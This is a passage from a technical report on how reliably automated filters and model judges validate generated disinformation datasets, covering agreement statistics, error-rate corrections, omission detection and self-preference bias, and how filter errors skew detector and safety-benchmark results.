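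That measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, and each worker's own vote counts towards the majority. If three workers flipped coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, because a worker is in the minority only when the other two both give the opposite answer. With five workers, the figure would be 69%. An F1 of 79.5% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, particularly if only a few workers judged each sentence.

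A better remedy is to check a sample with plenty of both kinds of article, such as VLPrompt's 80 acceptances and 80 rejections. If the 23 borderline cases count as the filter's errors, raw agreement is 137 ÷ 160, or 86%, and kappa is 0.71. If they count as correct rejections, raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1.

A kappa measured on a balanced sample doesn't apply to a method's full output. Under the assumptions behind the recall table, kappa would be 0.76 on a random sample of VLPrompt's output and 0.29 on one from the detail-level question-answer method. Reporting the filter's recall and false-acceptance rate separately for each method would be more useful than any single agreement figure.

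### Agreement on rating scales

Many automated judges give a rating instead of a yes or no, and researchers often compare these ratings with human ones by correlation. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly. Vykopal and colleagues had two people rate each of the 840 texts on six five-point scales, then compared GPT-4's ratings with the average of the two. On whether a text supported the disinformation narrative, the correlation was 0.85 between the two people and 0.71 between GPT-4 and their average. On whether it introduced new arguments against the narrative, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.45.

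Correlation doesn't show whether a judge is consistently too generous. A judge that added one point to every human rating would have a correlation of 1, but many articles would wrongly pass a cutoff. GPT-4 gave higher average scores than people on all six questions. On the question about new arguments against the narrative, its ratings differed from the human average by 1.25 points on average, while the two people's ratings differed from each other by 0.35.

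These errors matter less when a researcher wants only to compare models. GPT-4 and human judges identified the same models as the safest and the most dangerous, and Vykopal and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can help to automate such assessments. They also warn that its results are not reliable for individual texts, which are what a qualification filter has to judge.

Krippendorff's alpha is better suited to ratings on a scale, because it counts a constant shift as disagreement:

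α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The version for ordered ratings counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. If the observed disagreement is a quarter of the disagreement expected by chance, alpha is 0.75. By convention, researchers treat an alpha of 0.8 or more as reliable and 0.667 or more as good enough for tentative conclusions.

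The same annotators can have very different alphas on different questions. For another part of *Can Large Language Models Detect Misinformation in Scientific News Reporting?*, two graduate students assessed 200 sets of summaries. Their alpha was 0.91 on whether a summary contained invented material and 0.53 on whether a summary made of extracted sentences was good.

Huang and colleagues used alpha to validate the judge in VEX-Bench. Two of the researchers scored 100 articles from 1 to 5 on five properties, including how credible the sources appeared and how much effort it would take to check the claims. They saw only the text and could not search the web. Alpha between the main judge, GPT-5.2, and the human raters was at least 0.667 on every property and at least 0.8 on source credibility.

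Huang and colleagues tuned the judge on some of those articles. They included five in its prompt as examples, chosen because the judge and people had been hard to align on them. A coding agent then revised the prompt repeatedly, measuring agreement on 50 of the 100 articles, until alpha was acceptable. The other 50 served as a test. This design is sound because tuning can inflate agreement on the articles used for it. However, it is unclear from the published agreement chart whether the results cover the test half or all 100 articles, so the reported alphas may partly reflect the tuning.

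Calibration also complicates the comparison with other judges. Huang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 short notes to correct tendencies they had observed, such as Gemini's habit of giving too much credit for dense citations. They report this in their appendix, but in their main results they describe both models as using the prompt without calibration. Even with these notes, agreement was somewhat lower for the two models than for GPT-5.2.

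Neither the VEX-Bench judge nor the human raters assessed whether an article was false, so even a perfect agreement score (alpha) would not validate the judge as a qualification filter.

### Correcting a filter's rates with human labels

Once people have labelled a sample of the generated articles, a researcher can use the filter's error rates to estimate how many in the full set are real falsifications. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this that builds on a 1978 formula for imperfect diagnostic tests.

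Two figures describe the filter. One is its recall, R, which statisticians call sensitivity. The other is its specificity, S, the share of failures that it rejects, which is 1 minus the false-acceptance rate. If g is the true share of good articles, the acceptance rate a follows from the same relation as VLPrompt's success rate earlier:

a = R × g + (1 − S) × (1 − g)

Solving for g gives

g = (a + S − 1) ÷ (R + S − 1)

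The example filter from the start of this report accepted 75% of articles, with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 60%. The formula gives (0.75 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70, which matches the human readers' count of 70 real falsifications in 100 articles.

In practice, the researcher runs the filter on every generated article but has people label only a sample. The labels give estimates of R and S for the formula. The sample has to include articles the filter rejected, because otherwise the filter's recall would appear to be 100%. A researcher who samples accepted and rejected articles separately, as Sun and colleagues did, must first weight each group by its share of the full output.

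The estimate of g has two sources of uncertainty, the number of articles that the filter processed and the number that people labelled. Lee and colleagues combine them in one variance:

variance = [a(1 − a) ÷ n + (1 − g)² × S(1 − S) ÷ m₀ + g² × R(1 − R) ÷ m₁] ÷ (R + S − 1)²

Here n is the number of articles that went through the filter, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled good articles. A 95% interval is g plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments so that the interval works better for small samples.

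With the example filter, 10,000 generated articles and 100 human labels (70 good articles and 30 failures), the interval is 70% plus or minus 14.5 percentage points. Running the filter on a million articles would reduce the margin only to 14.4 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Using 1,000 human labels instead would reduce the margin to 4.9 points.

Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot set of about ten good articles and ten failures, then using the early error rates to decide how many more of each to label. If the filter's verdicts on failures are much less predictable than its verdicts on good articles, extra labelled failures may narrow the interval more than extra labelled good articles would.

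The result is a better estimate for the whole collection. A researcher can learn from it, for example, that 16% of a dataset's "false" articles are mislabelled copies or paraphrases, but not which articles those are.

### When the correction makes things worse

The denominator of the formula, R + S − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that accepts good articles and failures equally often. Because the correction divides by J, it magnifies any error in the acceptance rate or the specificity. An acceptance rate that is one percentage point too high raises the estimate of g by two points when J is 0.5 and by ten points when J is 0.1.

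Using one set of error rates for several generation methods is riskier. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays valid when the share of good articles changes, as long as the filter's output depends only on whether an article is good. A filter that detects changed themes more easily than changed details does not meet that condition.

Suppose that a filter keeps 90% of the good articles from a theme-changing method but only 40% of those from a detail-changing method, and 10% of the failures from both. Half of the first method's articles are good, and 60% of the second's are. The filter would accept 50% of the first method's output and 28% of the second's. If the researcher measured the error rates only on the first method and applied them to both, the estimates would be

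theme-changing method: (0.50 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.80 = 0.50

detail-changing method: (0.28 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.80 = 0.225

The second method is better, but the correction makes it look less than half as good. Correcting with the second method's own error rates would give a denominator of 0.30 and an estimate of 0.60, which is the true value.

Reversals like this also happen with real data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.094 for Gemma's answers and 0.382 for Qwen's. In one comparison that used shared error rates, the corrected result favored the wrong model with high confidence. On mathematics, a stronger judge had similar J values for the two models, 0.642 and 0.671, so using shared error rates was easier to justify.

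Fiedler's simulations show that the correction can be worse than no correction. When the judge had a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw acceptance rates, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. The true difference in accuracy was only five percentage points, so a modest bias was enough to change the conclusion.

An alternative called PPI++ held up better in these simulations. It starts from the share of good articles in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it for any difference between the filter's acceptance rates:

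g = h + λ × (a − aₕ)

Here h is the share of labelled articles that people judged good, aₕ is the filter's acceptance rate on those articles, and a is its rate on the rest. The weight λ depends on how informative the filter is. A poor filter gets a weight close to zero, which leaves the human result almost unchanged. Suppose people judge 70% of a sample good, and the filter accepts 78% of that sample but 75% of the remaining articles. With a λ of 0.5, the estimate is 70% + 0.5 × (75% − 78%) = 68.5%. However, every generation method needs its own labelled sample.

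Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between models, before relying on any shared correction. The interval for that difference must include zero for sharing to be justified, but this does not prove that sharing is safe, because a small sample often gives a wide interval. VLPrompt's check used ten accepted and ten rejected articles per method, which is far too few to establish that the filter treats all eight methods alike.

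Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth and assume that people have resolved any disagreements. For VLPrompt, the success rate depends heavily on how people judge borderline articles, of which there were 23. About 35% of the detail-level question-answer method's attempts produced a usable article if borderline articles count as good and are spread evenly over the methods, but at most 8.4% did if they count as failures. Labelling more articles would not reduce this difference, because it comes from the choice of standard.

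## Controlled tests of whether models notice differences between texts

Researchers can avoid disputes over borderline articles by deleting a sentence or changing a fact themselves, so that they know the right answer in advance. The most detailed experiments of this kind used poems, code and clinical notes instead of news, but they test an ability that any model needs to compare a generated article with its source.

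### Finding missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asking them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 texts were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to software code. It graded the models by F1 score, so they could not do well by repeating the whole original.

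The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. No model scored above 40% on pull requests. A simple program that compares the two texts line by line would find every missing line.

Fu and colleagues also ran a reversed version of the test on three of the models, inserting lines from a *Harry Potter* dataset instead of removing lines. On poems, all three scored about 99.5% at finding insertions, but only 30% to 74% at finding omissions. On pull requests, they scored at least 86% on insertions and 29% to 36% on omissions. Part of this gap may come from the choice of insertions, since a line about Harry Potter stands out in code. An invented paragraph in the style of the Harrow Bay report would stand out less.

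The models did worse on poems and number sequences when fewer lines were missing. This suggests that a filter that has to notice a single missing sentence may do poorly.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text. For each word, the model computes a query, compares it with a key for every earlier word, and takes most of its information from the words whose keys match best. An inserted line has keys of its own, but a deleted line leaves none in the edited text for a query to match. The line is still in the original, but the model has to determine that it has no counterpart in the edited text.

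To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. The improvement fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look. A filter could not add such markers, since it would have to know where the gaps were.

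A newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, does far better on two of the three kinds of text. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard way to describe evaluations so that others can repeat them, includes a rerun of AbsenceBench with this model. It scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. On pull requests it scored 23.4% with one reconstruction of the test and 44.7% with another, so the result depended heavily on the set-up. Scores for more recent models are hard to find, and the benchmark's own leaderboard, in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, covers only the original 14 models.

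AbsenceBench deletes whole lines and leaves the others untouched, whereas rewriting an article can change every sentence. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score on the benchmark would not show that a model can find omissions in a rewritten article.

### One planted error in a clinical note

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a model judge notices omissions in texts that do not copy their source. They studied AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. The judge read the transcript and the note to look for problems. Because a note summarises a conversation in different words, the judge could not find errors by matching lines.

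The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They used 495 of the pairs for their main results.

The judge had eight versions, one for each combination of three choices. It checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

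The main measure was how often the judge scored the flawed note below its clean copy. Ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Two versions of a judge from a second model family showed the same gap, scoring about 0.95 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

In practice the judge sees one note without a clean copy to compare it with, so a score of 0.94 does not mean that a filter would catch 94% of changes. The version with the highest paired score on omissions flagged 8.3% of the single notes that had an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

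### Why rewording the request did not help

Suppose a patient mentions an allergy to an antibiotic. If the note names the wrong antibiotic, the judge can check that statement against the transcript. If the note omits the allergy, there is no statement to check, so the judge has to go through the transcript, decide what matters and look for each item in the note. Asking the judge "Is anything missing?" does not make it do this.

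Asking about omissions mostly made the judge flag more notes, whether or not they had omissions. In the version that gave eight yes-or-no answers, adding the question about missing information raised the share of notes with omissions that it flagged from 9.6% to 42.3%, and the share of clean notes that it flagged from 7.4% to 32.1%.

One change of wording helped a little. A judge that Fox and colleagues' company already used commercially was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Replacing this with an instruction to report them raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes, and its paired score on omissions was only 0.556. An automated search for better prompts produced no gain on notes held back for testing.

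### Listing facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task. In their pipeline, a model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining one. The judge then looks for each fact in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes.

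The other method put similar instructions into a single prompt, which the automated search had written. At first the judge had no allowance for reasoning and could not carry out the steps properly. With a large allowance, it flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of clean notes.

| Method | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
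|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge checks support only, one yes-or-no answer | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Judge also checks for omissions, eight yes-or-no answers | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Judge also checks for omissions, eight scores | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline that checks each fact | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts, with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

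The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of pairs, giving an ordinary judge the list of facts raised its paired score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. Giving the judge more room to reason, without the list, raised the score to 0.670. A simpler pipeline that checked every fact separately reached 0.786.

Averaging the pipeline's answers also hides omissions, just as AlignScore's average hides false sentences. With about 38 facts to check, one missing fact barely changes the average. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. On the smaller set, a cutoff on this average caught 7.6% of the omissions while flagging 2.1% of clean notes. Flagging any note with a missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions at the same false alarm rate.

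The pipeline is worse than ordinary judges at detecting added content, because an invented statement removes no fact from the list. Both methods also fail when the note repeats the missing fact elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

The false-alarm rates rose sharply on real notes. Fox and colleagues took 261 of these from their companion study, *One note in three* (2026), which examined three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those in which the companion study had confirmed no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the companion study missed.

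The researchers sell evaluation tools and designed the pipeline. One of them, a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge gave different verdicts. The physician did not know which verdict came from which system, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. No independent clinician has labelled the omissions.

### What this suggests for news

Neither study used news articles, so applying these results to news is an inference. The clinical test resembles the filter's task in that the judge compares two texts that express the same facts in different words. If the results carry over, a model judge should notice an invented or altered claim much more reliably than a missing one.

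A judge that misses an omission would classify the generated article as a paraphrase. A test of whether the source entails the article makes the same mistake. The filter would then discard a misleading article from the false half of a dataset, or keep one in the true half.

GPT-3.5's explanations of its VLPrompt verdicts often mentioned omissions, which seems to contradict this. But the models had rewritten those articles extensively, so there were probably many omissions to find, whereas each clinical note had only one.

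A news filter could list the facts in the source article and check whether the generated article states, contradicts or omits each one. To catch invented claims, it would also have to list the claims in the generated article and check them against the source. At the prices Fox and colleagues paid, running one of these two checks on 10,000 articles would cost about $4,500 with the pipeline and $460 with the single prompt.

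Deciding which omissions matter would be harder for news than for clinical notes, because a clinical note is supposed to contain every important fact, while an honest news summary can leave many out. Even for clinical facts, two models grading importance without written criteria agreed with a kappa of only 0.18, while a different pair with written criteria reached 0.66. A news filter would need its own criteria, based on whether an omission would change what readers conclude.

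### Judging an article without its source

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied AI systems that forecast events from news reports. To test how well models recognise fabricated news, they showed four models 975 passages, each on its own with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. A fifth of the passages were fabricated.

The last column of the table is Youden's J, here the first percentage minus the second.

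| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 0.32 |

The models caught nearly every fabrication, but they also flagged many true reports. According to Zhang and Stadie, this happened because the models could not check events from after their training data ended, so real news looked as unfamiliar as invented news.

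The fabricated passages described events that had never happened. In a harder test, Zhang and Stadie changed one fact in each of 46 genuine articles, and three of the models flagged only 35% of the altered articles. In a similar test, the same three models flagged 34% of unaltered genuine passages, so a flag gave almost no information about whether someone had changed a fact.

At these rates, a qualification filter that kept the articles the model flagged as fabricated would keep about a third of the articles with one falsified fact and about a third of the verbatim repeats, which are genuine news.

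A judge that has the source article only has to detect that the library will open on Sundays in one text and close in the other, rather than estimate how unusual a true story can be.

Comparing passages can help models detect fabrication even without the source. When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one in 94% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The models could evidently tell which passage looked most suspicious, but not how suspicious a passage had to look to be likely false. This test again used wholly invented events. Neither test gave the models the original of an altered article, so neither measures how much access to the source would improve detection of a single changed fact.

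### Judges that assess their own model's output

Researchers sometimes use the same model to write articles and to filter them, as F3 did with GPT-3.5. This may introduce self-preference, the tendency of model judges to rate their own output more favourably than other judges would.

Two studies from 2026 found such a tendency. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each judge gave its own medical answers with the rank outside judges gave them. The judges favoured their own answers even after the researchers accounted for presentation order and generous scoring. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, yet Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

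The judges in that study favoured their own answers even without knowing who had written them, and naming the author slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the author's identity does not solve the problem.

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges prefer text they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing texts of similar predictability. Among the most predictable texts, the measure of self-preference was 1.48 for coding tasks and 1.03 for health questions, where 1 means no preference. Predictability therefore did not fully explain the bias in coding, but little bias remained on health questions.

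Self-preference is easy to overestimate. A judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, and it might choose another model's wrong answer just as often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers those of an equally capable model that makes mistakes on the same questions. If the rates are 60% and 57%, only the difference of three percentage points counts as self-preference.

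Other tests found no effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores for three models' answers to the same questions, after subtracting human scores and the average leaning of judges from other model families. The remaining preferences were at most 0.035 standard deviations in either direction, and none was statistically significant. *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between three judges' ratings of their own generated fake news and their ratings of each other's.

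These studies measured how favourably judges rate a text, whereas a qualification filter often checks whether two texts differ. Self-preference is most likely to matter when the filter rates credibility or quality. Its effect is harder to predict when the filter checks for changed facts, because finding a change is not a favourable rating of the text.

Using a judge from another model family is a simple precaution. A different model from the same family may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that judges can also favour their own family's output.

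A researcher can also measure self-preference by having two models judge both sets of articles. Suppose judge A keeps 80% of model A's articles and 70% of model B's, while judge B keeps 74% and 72%. Both judges keep more of model A's articles, perhaps because those articles are better. But the gap is 10 points for judge A and 2 points for judge B. Article quality alone cannot explain this 8-point difference, so it may reflect self-preference in one or both judges.

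## How filter errors change detector and safety-test results

If the filter accepts a copy of a true article as disinformation, a detector that correctly classifies the copy as true is scored as wrong. Training on such copies leads a detector to associate true reports with the label "fake". Wrongly rejecting changed articles adds no wrong labels, but it changes which kinds of falsehood the dataset contains.

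### The ceiling on a detector's recall

A detector's recall is the share of articles labelled "fake" that it flags as false. Suppose a share c of those articles are copies or paraphrases of true reports. A detector that judges every article's truth correctly flags only the others, so

measured recall = 1 − c

Huang and McKeown found entailment rates of 7.8% and 3.2% among replacement sentences before filtering. These are realistic values for c. In a dataset that kept all the entailed sentences, a perfect detector would have a measured recall of 92.2% or 96.8%. If the dataset also contained an equal number of true articles, the detector's accuracy would be 96.1% or 98.4%.

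Real detectors make mistakes, and some of those mistakes earn credit on mislabelled articles. If a detector flags a share r of real falsifications and a share f of true articles, then

measured recall = (1 − c) × r + c × f

Take a careful detector that catches 95% of real falsifications and wrongly flags 5% of true articles, and a suspicious one that catches 90% and wrongly flags 40%:

| Copies among the "fake" articles | Careful detector's measured recall | Suspicious detector's measured recall |
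|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 7.8% | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| 15% | 81.5% | 82.5% |

The suspicious detector scores higher than the other detector once copies exceed 12.5%. A researcher who reports only recall would miss the problem, which is visible in the suspicious detector's 40% false-alarm rate on the true half of the dataset.

A detector can score above the ceiling if it responds to something other than truth. For example, machine-written paraphrases may share a style with machine-written falsehoods, and a detector that recognises this style could reach 100% on a dataset where a perfect fact-checker would reach 92.2%.

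The ceiling applies only when the source articles are true. *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem* created its false articles by rewriting celebrity stories that fact-checkers had already found false. Close copies are therefore correctly labelled as false, and the risk comes from rewrites that drift from the source. Three annotators compared 400 sampled articles with their originals. All of the lighter rewrites described the same events as the originals, but only 90% to 92% of the freest rewrites did.

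### Methods that mostly copy can look hard to detect

Copies do the most damage to comparisons between generation methods. Suppose the output of two methods goes through the same filter, which keeps 90% of real falsifications and 5% of copies. Method A falsifies 70% of its source articles and method B falsifies 10%, and both copy the rest. A detector that catches 90% of real falsifications and flags 5% of true articles then examines everything the filter kept.

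| Per 1,000 attempts | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Real falsifications generated | 700 | 100 |
| Real falsifications kept | 630 | 90 |
| Copies kept | 15 | 45 |
| Copies as a share of kept articles | 2.3% | 33.3% |
| Detector's measured recall | 88.0% | 61.7% |

The detector catches both methods' falsifications equally well, but method B appears far more deceptive because a third of its "fake" articles are true. This error most affects methods that rarely succeed in falsifying an article, which may include the question-answer methods in the VLPrompt study.

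Human ratings of deceptiveness have the same weakness. Sun and colleagues asked people whether generated articles looked like real news (0) or fake news (1). The averages, each based on only ten articles rated by two people, ranged from 0.125 for VLPrompt to 0.563 for a longer version without style instructions. A copy of a professional medical report would probably score close to 0, so three copies among ten articles could lower an average from 0.40 to 0.28. That drop of 0.12 is slightly larger than the difference between the question-answer method (0.383) and the summary method (0.281). The human check of VLPrompt's accepted articles found no copies, so there is no sign that this happened.

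### Training detectors on unchecked articles

PropaNews offers some evidence of how mislabelled articles affect training. Huang and McKeown trained detectors on two versions of their data, one in which crowdsourcing workers had confirmed that the generated sentences were inaccurate and one in which nobody had checked them. They built the detectors on RoBERTa, a general language model, and GROVER, a model trained on news.

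Both were then tested on human-written articles from two fact-checking sites: 517 real and 369 fake from PolitiFact, and 430 real and 280 fake from Snopes. Because these articles never passed through the filter, its errors could not affect the test labels.

The table gives the average AUC (also called AUROC) over four runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. AUC is shown as a percentage, so 50 means random guessing.

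| Detector and test set | Trained on checked articles | Trained on unchecked articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, PolitiFact | 65.34 (4.5) | 60.39 (3.9) | 4.95 |
| GROVER, PolitiFact | 60.43 (6.2) | 55.23 (5.8) | 5.20 |
| RoBERTa, Snopes | 53.03 (3.7) | 51.52 (3.4) | 1.51 |
| GROVER, Snopes | 54.09 (2.8) | 52.39 (4.1) | 1.70 |

All four differences favour the checked data, but the runs varied a lot. The published spreads imply a standard error of about 3 points for the first difference, so four runs per training set are too few to rule out chance. The statistically significant results in the paper are for comparisons with earlier generation methods, not between the checked and unchecked data.

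Besides the human check, the two training sets differed in their articles, because Huang and McKeown drew a new sample of generated articles for the unchecked set. The checked set may still have contained true sentences. Workers had to mark a sentence as inaccurate if they could find no supporting evidence, and a quotation as inaccurate unless the person had used exactly those words.

Both sets came from a process that included the entailment filter, so the comparison estimates what human checking adds to an automated filter, but not how much the filter itself contributes.

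Huang and McKeown report as their main result that PropaNews beat the best earlier training data by up to 7.69 points, but this compares checked PropaNews articles (65.34) with unchecked articles from an earlier method (57.65). When neither set is checked, the advantage is only 2.74 points. The other 4.95 points appeared together with the human check and the new sample.

RoBERTa's results on PolitiFact improved as Huang and McKeown added unchecked data, then levelled off when the set reached five times its original size.

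### Experiments that vary the filter

No published experiment appears to vary the qualification filter for generated disinformation and measure the effect on detectors. The closest experiments use other kinds of generated data.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *AMRFact*, trained a model to recognise summaries that misstate a news article. They automatically inserted errors into accurate summary sentences, then filtered the results. An altered sentence S⁻ passed if

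P(S⁺ → S⁻) < τ₁ and relevance(D, S⁻) > τ₂

Here S⁺ is the original sentence, D is the news article, and τ₁ and τ₂ are cutoffs the researchers chose by experiment. The first condition rejects sentences whose meaning has not changed, and the second rejects those that differ too much from the article. Removing the filter lowered the trained model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accurate and inaccurate summaries) from 68.2% to 61.1%.

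This is the best evidence that such a filter can improve a detector, but it does not isolate the effect of removing copies, because the filter also removed irrelevant sentences. The amount of training data may have differed too. The researchers generated 141,570 altered sentences, but their final dataset contained about 7,900.

*A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that held the amount of data constant. The researchers divided generated texts into four groups by filter score and trained a model on 1,373 texts from each. The model's F1 score rose steadily from 0.285 for the lowest-scoring group to 0.411 for the highest. Training on the full collection gave 0.418, hardly better than the highest-scoring group alone. However, the test texts were also generated, so part of the improvement could come from learning patterns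 in the generator's output.

The benefit of filtering can vary widely between tests. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, training on unfiltered data lowered the score from 73.0 to 72.2 on one test and from 63.3 to 58.8 on another.

A small share of invalid items may barely affect a standard test score. *Bogus Bugs, Duplicates, and Revealing Comments* (2025) examined collections of software bugs used to train and test repair programs. About 5% of the test items were not real bugs, and the researchers concluded that these had no significant effect on measured performance. But the standard test did not show most of the benefit of filtering the training data. On bugs to which the researchers had added irrelevant debugging code, a program trained on filtered data fixed almost twice as many at the first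 attempt as one trained on unfiltered data.

### What strict filters leave out

A filter that requires large changes removes subtle falsehoods, which are often the hardest to detect. The benchmark then becomes easier, and detectors appear better than they are.

MANYFAKE gives an idea of how much difficulty depends on the type of falsehood. Wang and colleagues tested nine models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, on articles made in six ways. The table covers three of the models on the half of the dataset in which a model had revised each article one to three times. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash used medium reasoning effort. Every article in MANYFAKE is labelled fake, so the figures are recall, and a detector that called everything fake would score 100%.

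| Type of article | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expands on a false statement | 29.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
| Invented from a topic alone | 10.4% | 67.4% | 91.5% |
| Adds invented context to a true claim | 1.6% | 56.5% | 78.1% |
| Imitates an existing article | 12.4% | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Slightly misrepresents a true claim | 1.6% | 51.7% | 66.0% |
| Pairs a true claim with the wrong context | 1.8% | 47.3% | 65.8% |

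Newer models may do better, but articles built on a true claim were harder for all three than articles that expanded on a false one. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have reported high accuracy because their datasets were mostly completely invented stories.

Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of articles that expand on a false statement and articles that slightly misrepresent a true one. Gemini 3 Flash would catch 80.4% of them. A strict filter that kept 90% of the first type and 40% of the second would raise measured recall to 85.9%, although the detector had not changed. If 6% of the kept articles were then copies that the detector correctly passed as true, measured recall would fall to 80.7%. The two filter errors would almost cancel out, so the result would look normal.

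MANYFAKE is only indirect evidence for this effect, because Wang and colleagues did not vary a filter. The six types also differ in ways other than subtlety. The false statements came from the fact-checking site Snopes, so a detector's training data may include debunkings of some of them. A different model wrote the articles that imitate existing ones.

Some of the difficulty could also come from mislabeled articles, since MANYFAKE labels an article as fake based on how a model produced it. A slight misrepresentation is probably more likely than a complete invention to leave a claim essentially true. In the human check, reviewers could not confirm 18 articles as true or false. Even if all 18 were among the sample's 80 slight misrepresentations and were in fact true, a perfect detector would still reach 77.5% recall on that type, well above Gemini 3 Flash's 66.0%. But the reviewers checked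 the articles before the later revisions, so their check cannot rule out that those revisions removed some falsehoods.

Articles were also harder to detect after a model had added true facts or adjusted their style than after it had added invented authorities or extra background. A filter that averages support over all sentences, as AlignScore does, would be especially likely to reject the articles with added true facts.

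Some filters do not select for large changes. Bramhecha and colleagues set both an upper and a lower limit on overlap for BharatGather, so a detector's score on that dataset is weak evidence of how well it handles one-word reversals or complete rewrites. MedFabric's filter keeps errors that its judge missed, which probably also makes the benchmark harder for other models that make mistakes similar to the judge's.

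Filtering can also distort comparisons between generation methods. Sun and colleagues kept articles from only a small share of their attempts with the detail-level question-answer method. If the filter was more likely to pass articles with larger changes, the ones it kept were probably among the least subtle that the method produced. Detection results on those articles would then underestimate how hard typical detail-level falsifications are to detect.

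### Success rates in safety tests

Some safety tests measure how often a model produces disinformation when asked. If such a test counts every usable answer as a success, a model that returns the true article gets the same result as one that falsifies it. The test then overstates how often the first model produces disinformation.

VEX-Bench is open to this error. Huang and colleagues calculate its main score as

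VEX = SR × NR × average of five ratings

SR is the share of outputs in a valid format, and NR is the share that are not refusals. The five ratings cover how checkable the article's claims are, how much harm it could do, how credible its sources appear, how closely it resembles real journalism and how much effort it would take to verify, but not whether it is false.

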